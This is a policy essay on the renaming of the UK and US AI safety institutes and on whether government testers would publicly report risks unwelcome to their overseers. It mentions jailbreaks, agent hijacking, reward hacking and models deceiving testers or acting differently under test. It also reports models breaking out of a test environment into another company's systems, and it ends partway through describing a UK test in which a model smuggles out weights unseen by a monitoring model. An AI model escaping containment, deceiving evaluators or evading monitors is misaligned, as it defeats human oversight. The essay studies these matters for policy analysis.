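# The renaming of the US and UK AI safety institutes and what it shows about official warnings of AI risk

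## The two institutes and how their names changed

The UK's AI Security Institute (the UK institute, or AISI) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (the US center, or CAISSI) are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Each began in November 2023 as its country's "AI Safety Institute". The UK institute took its present name in February 2025 and kept its initials. The US center became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took its current name at the end of September 2026.

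### Why governments began to test AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can draft a letter, write software or explain a step in a chemical synthesis, because its developer trained it on an enormous body of text and code rather than for any one job. The developer cannot list in advance everything the model will be able to do. The developer's staff discover its abilities by testing it after training, and people outside the company often discover more after release.

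Until 2023 nearly all of that work happened inside the companies. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading developers, signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Few officials anywhere could judge whether that was sensible, because few had the skills to examine a model like GPT-4 and none had a right to see one before its release.

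They worried about two kinds of danger. One was misuse, where a person uses a model to help make a biological or chemical weapon, for example, or to break into computer systems. The other was loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Governments understood misuse more easily because it resembled threats that security agencies already dealt with. Loss of control was, and still is, harder to test for and far more disputed among researchers.

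### Two foundings in one week

Britain moved first. In the spring of 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, and in June it put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge. By September the group had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and was hiring researchers from companies and universities so that the government could run its own tests instead of relying only on developers' claims. On 1 and 2 November Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Sunak used the summit to turn the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still as chair. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and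 Technology. Its website describes it as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial".

The US AI Safety Institute came out of Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can withdraw it. Within days, Biden's Commerce Department announced the institute as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which calibrates instruments, sells reference materials and writes technical guidance that firms mostly follow by choice. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the institute's job was to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring interested organisations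 together in a consortium.

Biden's order did direct the Commerce Department to make developers of the very largest models report the results of their own safety tests to the department. But this requirement gave the institute no right of entry, and it lapsed with the order.

### How a voluntary test works

Neither country has a law that requires companies to give government testers their unreleased models, so each body gets access through voluntary agreements with developers. The US institute signed its first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, an article on the marketing site Knowledge Hub Media, dates the next three to 5 May 2026. The UK institute has expanded its agreement with Google DeepMind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in February 2025 that his company would keep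 working closely with the UK institute.

The American arrangement was still voluntary in the summer of 2026. An executive order that President Donald Trump signed that June "encourages" developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before its release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days.

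Once a company agrees, it usually lets the testers send queries to the model on the company's own servers. This is called pre-deployment access, which means permission for an outside body to test a model before the public can use it. The testers do not normally receive a copy of the model. How much they can learn depends a good deal on the terms. A model that refuses dangerous requests may still have the dangerous ability, and a determined attacker may find a way past the refusals, so testers would like a version without the safeguards as well as the version customers will get. They would also like more time, because they will find less in ten days than in two months.

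NIST's recruitment page, *Careers at CAISSI*, describes how the US center's teams test AI models for misuse. The cyber team measures how well a model finds flaws in software and writes code to exploit them, using both automated runs and human experts. The chemistry and biology team builds benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, for abilities such as predicting and designing biological molecules. Another team tries to attack the models through "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and "agent hijacking", in which hostile text planted in a web page or file takes over a model acting on a user's behalf.

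Researchers cannot test for loss of control as directly, because they cannot stage the real event. They look instead for abilities and behaviors that could contribute to it: whether a model can work unsupervised for long stretches, whether it can copy itself to another machine, whether it will deceive the person checking its work, and whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. The UK institute's research subjects include alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend) and control (keeping it in check even if it does not). Loss of control does not appear in the descriptions of the US center's six teams. The closest topic is "reward hacking", where a model earns a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. The center has also published a research blog post about cheating in tests of AI agents.

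All such tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that writes a working exploit can write exploits, but one that fails may have been prompted badly, given poor tools, or tested too briefly. So a finding of danger is much firmer evidence than a finding of none, and most readers will take "we did not observe this ability" as stronger evidence of safety than it is.

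The results then usually go first to the developer, which may fix the problems the testers found. The US center's Frontier Assessment team, which works with companies on pre-deployment tests, also writes "reports, briefings, and memos" for others in government. Only some results are made public. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in late 2024 and published the results. NIST lists that joint test among the center's output, along with draft guidelines and an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

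Government testers need no agreement to examine open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and run. The US center assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026. The UK institute tested the same model together with DeepSeek V4-Pro and found that on cyber tasks the two performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. The strongest American models are mostly closed, and the companies that make them decide whether the institutes can test them early. The institutes can therefore examine Chinese models more freely than the models of the companies they work with.

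Under their new names, the institutes still cannot license or fine developers, or halt a model's training or release. The British government said at the founding that its institute was not a regulator, and NIST has never been one in this field. An Associated Press story from November 2026, reposted by HeadTopics as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, contrasted AI with cars. The American road-safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards that manufacturers must meet, whereas AI companies under Biden voluntarily agreed to develop their models safely. Some researchers have proposed letting an institute's finding trigger a halt, but neither government has taken up the idea. An institute's influence comes from what it tells developers and ministers or the White House, and from what it publishes.

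### The political calendar and the new names

The UK renamed its institute after a change of government. Labour won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. By February 2025 the government had not produced a bill, and its public emphasis had moved to growth under its Plan for Change. In January it had published a blueprint for spreading AI through the economy. On 10 and 11 February France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting, and Britain and the United States both declined to sign its closing declaration.

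Three days later, on 14 February, the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, tied the new name to weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. In it, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security from the start. The same press release announced a separate agreement between the government and Anthropic, whose models the institute examines, on using AI in public services and looking for economic opportunities. The agreement is not evidence of pressure on anyone, but it does mean that an awkward finding about Anthropic would from then on be awkward for the government too.

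The break was sharper in Washington. Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order in his first week. The replacement, Executive Order 14179, which the House Science Committee (2026) dates to 23 January, instructed senior advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order; CustomsMobile reproduces the passage among its notes to the US Code. That included the Safety Institute, which continued for more than four months after its founding order was revoked. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. The center stayed within NIST and kept the task of testing models under voluntary agreements.

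Observers at the time disagreed about how much the US institute had changed. Investing News Network described "a sharp ideological divergence" from the old institute. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed the survival of the "core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Both commented within days of the announcement, before the center had published much under its new name that could settle the matter.

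The second American change had a different cause. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the order posted as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, it requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" for "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" on their websites and in their reports and correspondence. The order gives the new term the existing definition of the old one, so the technology is the same. Hindustan Times attributed the order to public opinion, which had turned against AI over jobs and electricity prices.

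NIST complied with the order within a day, and the new name was in public use by 30 September 2026. The center's careers page, last updated that day, uses the name CAISSI throughout. NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, was revised the same day and is titled *Super intelligence*. These dates show when the pages were edited, not when the change was decided, and no ministerial statement like Lutnick's seems to have accompanied it, but 30 September is the best date available. Reuters was using the name by 12 October, in a story that appeared on CNA as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

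Replacing "AI" with "SI" in the old name would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". NIST instead chose a name that stays close to the familiar initials and puts innovation ahead of standards. The list of tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* otherwise repeats almost word for word the one Lutnick issued in 2025.

| Date | Country | Name | Occasion |
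|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | UK | AI Safety Institute | Bletchley summit; successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| November 2023 | US | US AI Safety Institute | Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 |
| 14 February 2025 | UK | AI Security Institute | Kyle's speech in Munich, days after the Paris summit |
| 3 June 2025 | US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Lutnick's statement, after the repeal of Biden's order |
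| By 30 September 2026 | US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Trump's order of 29 September 2026 on the term "Super Intelligence" |

People who worry about these changes mostly worry that testers may one day find something that the people above them would much prefer not to announce. Testers might find that an American company's flagship model is dangerous while the White House is promoting that company's products abroad. Or the British institute might make a finding about a firm that can withdraw its cooperation the next morning. Such a risk is unwelcome, meaning that declaring it in public would hurt the interests of those who control the testing body or its access to models. Can anyone rely on the testing body to declare it?

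## Why a government body might not report an unwelcome risk

Late in 2024, shortly after Trump's election victory, Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed in Time that the United States, China and other countries sign a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The signatories would let AI development continue until it came "too close to loss of control". Each would then halt any potentially unsafe training within its borders and check that the others had done the same. Barten wanted the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States, China and other countries to decide when AI had come too close. The treaty would work only if those institutes were free to announce that it had.

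### Proposals that give the institutes a deciding role

Barten took the basic idea from a 2024 policy paper in *Science* by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other AI scientists. The paper recommended "if-then commitments", promises that take effect once testers find a specified dangerous ability. According to *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, some company heads and academics expect human-level AI within two or three years, while sceptics think it could take a decade. A treaty that restricts nothing until the danger is near is easier for both groups to sign, because its terms do not depend on which forecast is right.

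Barten said he chose the institutes because their staff know how to evaluate models and because, as public bodies, they are independent of the mostly private companies that build the models. He did not claim that they were independent of governments. Under his proposal, developers could go on building general-purpose models if they showed a regulator that the yearly risk of loss of control was below, say, 0.002%, the limit he gives for nuclear reactors. On a close reading, the institutes would draw the line and the regulator would judge whether a particular model had crossed it.

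When Barten reposted the article as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a reader called it clickbait to announce a solution and leave its crucial details for institutes to work out some day. Barten's side changed the title and conceded that others would have to fill in a lot, "including the crucial question of when to pause".

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) fills in some of the missing detail. It proposes that the institutes set a compute threshold and revise it over time. Models trained with more calculation than this would need oversight. Earlier proposals reviewed in the paper put the threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range, so whoever picks the number would strongly influence how many companies the treaty covers. Institutes or other public bodies would then examine models above the threshold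 during development, with some access to their inner workings. If the institutes determined that a model posed "unacceptable risk", the treaty countries would have to make sure that its development paused. The risk could be loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, so this trigger is wider than the one in Barten's article, and it applies to one model at a time.

The paper is less clear about what happens when an institute keeps quiet. In one sentence, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, so a model could not proceed without their approval. In the next, the pause follows when they determine that the model does pose one, so a model could proceed unless they objected. Scholefield and colleagues report the same split among other researchers. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, whereas Andrea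 Miotti and Akash Wasil would make developers prove it safe. An institute that was afraid to speak would block every model under the first rule and none under the second. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a pause that begins when the institutes determine that the risks have become unacceptable, so the second rule seems to be the intended one.

Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that an institute may be able to run the deepest tests only on models developed in its own country, because those tests need security clearances and privileged access. Other countries' institutes would have to accept the results. The American body would therefore be the main judge of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and a Chinese body would judge Chinese models. Barten's article counted China among the countries with an institute, but the 2025 paper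 notes that China had no official one, only five institutions that together did similar work.

Other plans leave the deciding body unnamed. In *The Closing Window* (2026), the aim is for governments to keep the ability to restrict AI training if they "came to believe" that going further posed unacceptable risks. Their own testers would be an obvious source of that belief. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) describes a bipartisan US bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require independent audits of AI companies and let the government step in when a model poses catastrophic risk. Under another bipartisan bill, reported in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of systems deemed capable of "catastrophic harm". A cabinet department is even closer to the president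 than a testing center inside NIST.

### The argument, premise by premise

The reason to worry about such plans comes down to four claims:

1. A conditional halt begins only if someone declares that the condition holds.
2. Other people control the declaring body's mandate, its choice of head, its money, its access to models and its right to publish.
3. Those people sometimes lose from a declaration.
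4. When they stand to lose, they will use their control to prevent the declaration, or the body's staff will hold back because they expect this.

If all four are true, a conditional halt is least likely when the risk comes from a model that a powerful government cares about.

Some plans start with a halt, so officials don't have to declare a danger to trigger one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a plan in September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), their bill would pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval before deployment. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a ban on large-scale training would last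 until conditions were no longer "catastrophically dangerous". The model in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) is similar, with a cap on training compute that rises once a condition holds. Under any of these plans, the limits stay in place if frightened officials say nothing. Ministers and companies would instead press officials to declare things safe too early, which is still a problem, but outsiders could at least challenge the text of that declaration. The plans would also hold back harmless models, and the Los Angeles Times considers the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass Congress.

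A warning can also come from outside government. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and within days members of Congress were proposing a law. An official institute matters most for dangers that have not yet caused an accident, which are the ones the conditional treaty is meant to address. Scholefield and colleagues accept that the public may respond only to concrete harm, so they also want companies to be required to report incidents.

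The claim about control is the least disputed. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the UK institute has no legislative basis, and political rather than technical decisions have changed its scope. The American center answers to the Commerce Department, and the companies decide which closed models either body may test early. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) warns that closeness to industry could lead to regulatory capture, in which an official body comes to serve the firms it should be watching. It also says that institutes are better placed to work with companies because they leave regulation to other agencies. The treaty would give up that advantage. A company that lets testers in today knows that they cannot stop a release, and it would have good reason to be less open with testers who could. The treaty would address this by making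 access compulsory.

Whether a declaration of risk hurts those in control depends on the finding. A warning about a domestic company that the government has partnered with or promoted would hurt them, and far more so if a treaty obliged them to shut down that company's training. But Washington may welcome a finding about a Chinese model, and a new government may welcome evidence that its predecessors were careless. If governments suppress unwelcome findings, the institutes should therefore report risks more readily in foreign models than in domestic ones. That pattern would not prove suppression, though, because the institutes can examine Chinese models more freely anyway.

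Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government which announces a sensible policy will often have reason to abandon it later, and that people act on this expectation. For example, a government may say that it will not build dams to protect houses on a flood plain, but people build there anyway because they expect it to change its mind once there are enough houses. A promise to act on a warning about AI has the same weakness. It is easy for ministers to make years before any warning, but by the time one arrives, share prices, jobs and military plans may depend on the model.

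The usual remedy is to give the decision to people the government cannot easily overrule, as many countries have done with interest rates. Giandomenico Majone, writing about European regulators, distinguished two kinds of delegation. Ministers normally delegate to save time or gain expertise, and they want an agent who does what they would have done. When they delegate to make a promise believable, they need someone more like a trustee, who is useful because they can refuse the ministers. Governments set up the AI institutes as expert agents, but the treaty proposals would use them as trustees. Barten's point that the institutes are public bodies is a good reason to trust them over companies, but it is not a reason to expect them to report a risk that the government would rather not hear about.

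Officials might avoid reporting an unwelcome risk without any minister intervening. In 1983 Barry Weingast and Mark Moran studied the US Federal Trade Commission, which many people then thought was out of control. They found that the kinds of case it brought shifted with the views of the senators who oversaw it. They also argued that a lack of visible oversight does not show a lack of influence, since officials who can guess what their overseers want will rarely need correcting. If staff at an AI institute avoid drafting an unwelcome report for this reason, there will be no order to drop it for anyone to find.

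Officials also have reasons to resist. Daniel Carpenter's history of the US Food and Drug Administration, *Reputation and Power* (2010), attributes much of the agency's strength to the care it took over its reputation with scientists, doctors and the public. An AI tester who keeps quiet about a risk that then causes a disaster loses a reputation built over a career. Testers with rare skills can also find other jobs, and some will talk to reporters. The fourth claim is better read as a tendency than a rule, and its strength depends on how well staff are protected and how much they value their own reputations.

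### Five conditions for a useful warning

A declaration, in the sense that matters here, is a public official statement that a stated risk exists or that a model has crossed a stated threshold. For one to do any good, five things have to be in place:

- Permission to study the risk. The mandate has to cover the subject, and managers have to let staff spend time on it.
- Access to the models. Testers need the strongest models, early enough for a finding to change something.
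- A competent finding. The tests have to be good enough to support a claim about harm as well as ability. Righetti points out that a model which can answer biology questions may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon, and he suggests designing tests whose results would convince a sceptical official, such as a randomised trial with non-experts.
- Freedom to publish. The institute must be able to release the finding without the consent of anyone who would lose by it, including the company that supplied the model.
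- Someone who must respond. A minister, regulator or treaty partner has to have a duty to act on the finding, or at least to answer it in public.

A warning fails if any of these five conditions is missing. If, for illustration, each had an independent 90% chance of holding, all five would hold only 59% of the time. They are probably not independent, because the same minister may write the mandate and approve the press releases. A change in that minister's attitude could then remove permission and freedom to publish together.

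Outsiders will find it hard to tell which condition has failed. They can see when nobody responds to a published warning. But if the institute is not allowed to study a risk, cannot get access to the model, runs a poor test or is not allowed to publish its findings, they see no warning in each case.

### How much an institute's silence is worth

An invented example shows how to interpret that silence. Suppose an institute tests 2,000 new models, of which 200 (10%) carry a serious risk. It detects 80% of the real risks and raises a false alarm over 5% of the safe models.

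A free institute publishes everything it finds: 160 correct warnings and 90 mistaken ones. It says nothing about the other 1,750 models, of which 40, or about 2.3%, are dangerous ones it missed. Bayes' rule gives the same probability of danger when there is no warning: (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.023. So a reader who thought a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous can lower that to 2.3% if a free institute tests it and gives no warning.

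Suppose someone withholds half the warnings, correct and mistaken alike. The institute then issues 80 correct warnings and 45 mistaken ones, and 120 of the 1,875 models with no warning are dangerous. When a reader sees no warning for a model, their estimate of the chance that it is dangerous should fall only from 10% to 6.4%. If someone withholds every warning, the reader learns nothing from the lack of one, and the estimate should stay at 10%.

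| Warnings withheld | Warnings published | Models with no warning | Dangerous models among them | Chance that a model with no warning is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 1,750 | 40 | 2.3% |
| Half | 125 | 1,875 | 120 | 6.4% |
| All | 0 | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |

Published warnings are equally reliable in the first two rows. With nothing withheld, 160 of the 250 warnings are correct, or 64%. With half withheld, 80 of 125 are correct, which is also 64%. This kind of suppression makes the absence of a warning weaker evidence of safety, but leaves published warnings as believable as before.

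Even if an institute's staff are free to speak, its silence reassures people much less when they cannot see that freedom. Suppose a reader thinks an institute is equally likely to be completely free or completely muzzled. For that reader, a dangerous model has a 60% chance of producing no warning (the average of 20% and 100%), and a safe one has a 97.5% chance. These figures are the same as when someone withholds half the warnings, so hearing no warning again lowers the reader's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous only to 6.4%.

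Governments have a reason of their own not to interfere with testers. Ministers who want hospitals and banks to adopt AI would like people to feel reassured when the institute reports no problems, but people have no reason to feel reassured if the institute isn't free to report them. Ministers are still tempted to take that freedom away when the institute finds a serious risk, even though they benefit from it the rest of the time. This is the time-inconsistency problem that Kydland and Prescott described.

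Officials sometimes have good reason to withhold a warning. If a careful review caught all 90 mistaken warnings and let the 160 correct ones through, every published warning would be right, and a model with no warning would have a 2.2% chance of being dangerous, slightly lower than under the free institute. The review would also keep 90 harmless projects from being halted under the treaty. So evidence that an official delayed or stopped a report shows little without knowing the official's reason and whether the report was sound.

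### Other ways to read the new names

So far the argument concerns what a government could do to an institute, and a change of name is weak evidence that a government has done any of it. The renamings have at least three innocent explanations, each with some support from people who commented at the time.

One reason is ordinary democratic control, in which an elected government changes the body's priorities. Voters replaced both governments in 2024, and new ministers normally change what public offices work on. SC Magazine UK linked the British name to the change of government. Carvao (2025) calls the American renaming "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities", from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. Carvao regrets the change, as do the technology experts quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency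 drops focus on bias in AI*, who saw the British government "pivoting away" from safety towards national security. But people who dislike these choices can still accept that ministers were entitled to make them, since nobody elected the testers. A published change of priorities also does readers fairly little harm, because they can see which subject has left the task list and stop taking the institute's silence about it as reassurance.

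Another possibility is that the institute was renamed to protect its existing work. An institute with "safety" in its title was politically vulnerable in Washington in 2025, and sympathetic officials may have thought that a name about standards and innovation would let the testing continue. MacKenzie, who welcomed the survival of the core mission, credited it to support from lawmakers in both parties, industry groups and the public. Officials with that kind of support had reason to protect the work, and changing the name was an easy way to do so.

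The new names may instead be mere labels. Kyle told MPs, in a statement published by UK Parliament, that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported on 29 May 2025 that an early draft of the press release gave the US body largely the same responsibilities as before. This suggests that its tasks were fairly settled while its name was still open. But the draft name kept the word "Safety" and the name Lutnick announced five days later did not, so the word apparently mattered to somebody.

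These explanations and the worry about suppression lead to different expectations:

| Reading | Official texts | Money | Published output | Conduct under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic steering | Ministers openly add and drop subjects | Budgets follow the new priorities | Less on dropped subjects, normal candour on the rest | Staff publish unwelcome findings on any subject still in the mandate |
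| A name that protects old work | Wording changes more than tasks do | Steady, or better than at similar offices | Much the same research under blander titles | Leaders avoid public fights, and the work is at risk if they leave |
| A mere label | New name, same task list | No break at the renaming | No break at the renaming | The same as before the renaming, good or bad |
| Suppression | Possibly no change at all | Possibly no change, or cuts after a bad finding | Frank about foreign models, quiet about domestic ones | Findings come out late, through leaks, or never |

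The official texts are good evidence of whether a government has redirected an institute's work or only renamed it. They are nearly useless for detecting suppression, because a minister can stop a report without rewriting the mandate. Funding has a similar limit, since a well-funded laboratory can produce excellent reports that are never published. Published output is more informative, but differences in access distort it.

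An institute's conduct under political pressure is the best evidence of whether its warnings are being suppressed, but it is also the hardest evidence to get. It requires a finding that someone in power did not want published, and enough of a record to show what happened next. If an institute publishes a serious warning about a leading domestic company against its minister's wishes, that is strong evidence against suppression. A year without such a warning is much weaker evidence for suppression, since the institute may have found nothing alarming or may never have had the chance to look.

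## What the British documents changed

The government explained the renaming four times in ten days, and its accounts do not quite match. On 14 February 2025 it issued a press release, and Peter Kyle gave a speech in Munich, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. On 24 February Kyle (2025) wrote about the change to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, and made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025). To find out whether the mandate changed, we can compare these four texts with the institute's founding papers and with the research plans it published after the publicity had died down.

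### The mandate before the renaming

The founding document is DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) presented to Parliament that November. DSIT gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI, and named four subjects for its early tests:

- abilities that could help people do harm, such as making weapons or breaking into computers
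- effects on society, including manipulation, biased answers and systemic discrimination
- how well a system's safeguards stand up to attack
- loss of control, including whether a model can deceive its operators or copy itself

DSIT also defined "AI safety" as understanding and preventing almost any kind of harm from AI, deliberate or accidental. It defined "AI security" much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves from theft, disruption and other attacks. Under those definitions, nearly everything Kyle described in 2025, from weapons to fraud, was safety work. He was using "security" to mean national security and protection from crime. Hogarth's claim that the institute had focused on security from the start is reasonable in Kyle's sense of the word, but in DSIT's original sense security was part of one subject out of four.

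The institute narrowed its plans within three months. In a paper on its approach to testing, the AI Safety Institute (2024) limited its misuse work to chemistry, biology and cyber-attacks. It described its societal work as studying how talking to AI systems affects people and what people use the systems for. This description no longer included bias, although the paper reported a study of it.

The researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model, playing a friend, recommend a career to each one, to test whether the advice depended on the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, one model chose diplomat in 93% of cases and historian in 4%. With less affluent parents, it chose diplomat in 13% and historian in 74%. This was a clear result on bias, a subject Kyle would later exclude. But the institute said its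 next societal studies would focus on psychological and "epistemic" effects, meaning effects on what people know and believe. So its staff were already moving away from bias a year before the renaming, under a Conservative government.

The UK government's paper on the scope of the Bletchley summit also gives Kyle some support. The organisers concentrated on misuse and loss of control, and pointed to work by the OECD, the Council of Europe and others on other harms.

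### Before and after

The later document is the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*. The technology trade body techUK (2025) summarised it on 6 May, less than three months after the renaming. The table compares it with the founding papers and the four texts of February 2025.

| Subject | Founding papers, 2023–24 | Four texts, February 2025 | Research agenda, May 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
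| Chemical and biological misuse | Included | Included | Included, details withheld | Stayed |
| Cyber misuse | Included | Included | Included | Stayed |
| Weak safeguards | Included | Speech only | Included | Stayed |
| Loss of control | Included | Missing from the press release; strong in the speech; cautious in the letter and statement | Several teams | Stayed |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Included | Not mentioned | Included as "human influence" | Stayed |
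| Wider effects on society | Included | Not mentioned | Included as "societal resilience" | Stayed in a new form |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse and other crime | Cyber-crime only | New team with the Home Office | Included | Added |
| Defence and cyber agencies | General promise to use their expertise | Named partners | Named partners | Strengthened |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded | Absent | Dropped |
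| Freedom of speech | Not a listed subject | Excluded | Absent | Nothing to drop |

The named partners were the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (part of the Ministry of Defence), the National Cyber Security Centre, and the Laboratory for AI Security Research.

Kyle's assurance that the institute's work "won't change" holds for most of these rows. It fails for bias and for crime, where he announced a new team in the same press release. The department's release also describes the announcement as a "reset" of a "revitalised" institute, which is hard to reconcile with his assurance. The assurance is best read as a promise about the institute's core work of testing frontier models for severe risks, and the documents support him on that.

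He changed his wording on bias during those ten days. In the release and the letter, the institute "will not focus" on it, which is an instruction about future work. In the statement to Parliament, its work "doesn't centre on" deciding what counts as bias, which describes what staff were already doing. The description is more accurate, but the instruction restricted staff in a way that a description would not have. Researchers can return to a low-priority subject after an interesting result, but they need the minister's agreement to return to one he has ruled out.

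Freedom of speech is the odd entry, because DSIT had never made it a subject for the institute. The closest subjects in the founding paper were disinformation and effects on democracy. Kyle may have wanted to reassure Republicans in Washington, who often described work on misinformation as censorship. Lutnick made a similar complaint when he renamed the American institute four months later.

### The critics who regretted the loss of social harms

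Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" to see bias cut from the institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the rebranding "disappointing", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025). Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, worried that if ministers stopped asking what data goes into AI models, big internet platforms would decide.

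In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle answered the question about a plan by saying the department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people developing remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are fit to use. This answer was incomplete because, as Kyle described them, neither programme tests frontier models before their release. A university could repeat the career-advice study with an ordinary chatbot account, but it could not easily examine an unreleased model and report the bias to the developer in time for a fix. Kyle did not assign that job to anyone else in his letter.

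The documents give less support to Dudfield's point about training data. DSIT had mentioned tools for finding bias in training data only as one example of what the institute might build.

The institute still planned to study some social harms, so any critics who thought it had dropped them all were also mistaken. Its research agenda included overreliance on AI, disruption of the labour market, and the mass spread of AI-generated content. The institute described this work on "societal resilience" as new for 2025. Its human-influence team was running experiments on persuasion and on the emotional attachments that people form to chatbots. One planned study would test whether people who take advice from AI on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. The agenda therefore still covered career advice, but it no longer included the question of whether a model steers poorer teenagers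 away from diplomacy.

### Did loss of control disappear?

Two outlets published opposite readings of the change at 00:01 London time on 14 February, before Kyle spoke in Munich. Fortune's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform public services* (Meyer, 2025) said the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on AI "running amok". *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025), from the regulatory news service MLex, described a broader role, with crime added to the existing work on "existential risks".

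Meyer's reading was understandable. The press release covers weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child abuse images, but never mentions loss of control. The name also suggested threats from hostile people, and humans can lose control of a model without anyone hostile being involved.

But Kyle contradicted this reading in Munich. He told the conference that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could "undermine human control". He said that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs". Ten days later he was more restrained in the letter and the statement, where he cited the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility of risks coming "from the models themselves", and added that nobody yet knew their full extent. He still told Parliament that the institute would be critical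 to dealing with them.

The research agenda settles the matter. The institute described several lines of work on loss of control:

- Its autonomous systems team had built 50 tasks to measure the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, while doing a legitimate job and without a second model noticing.
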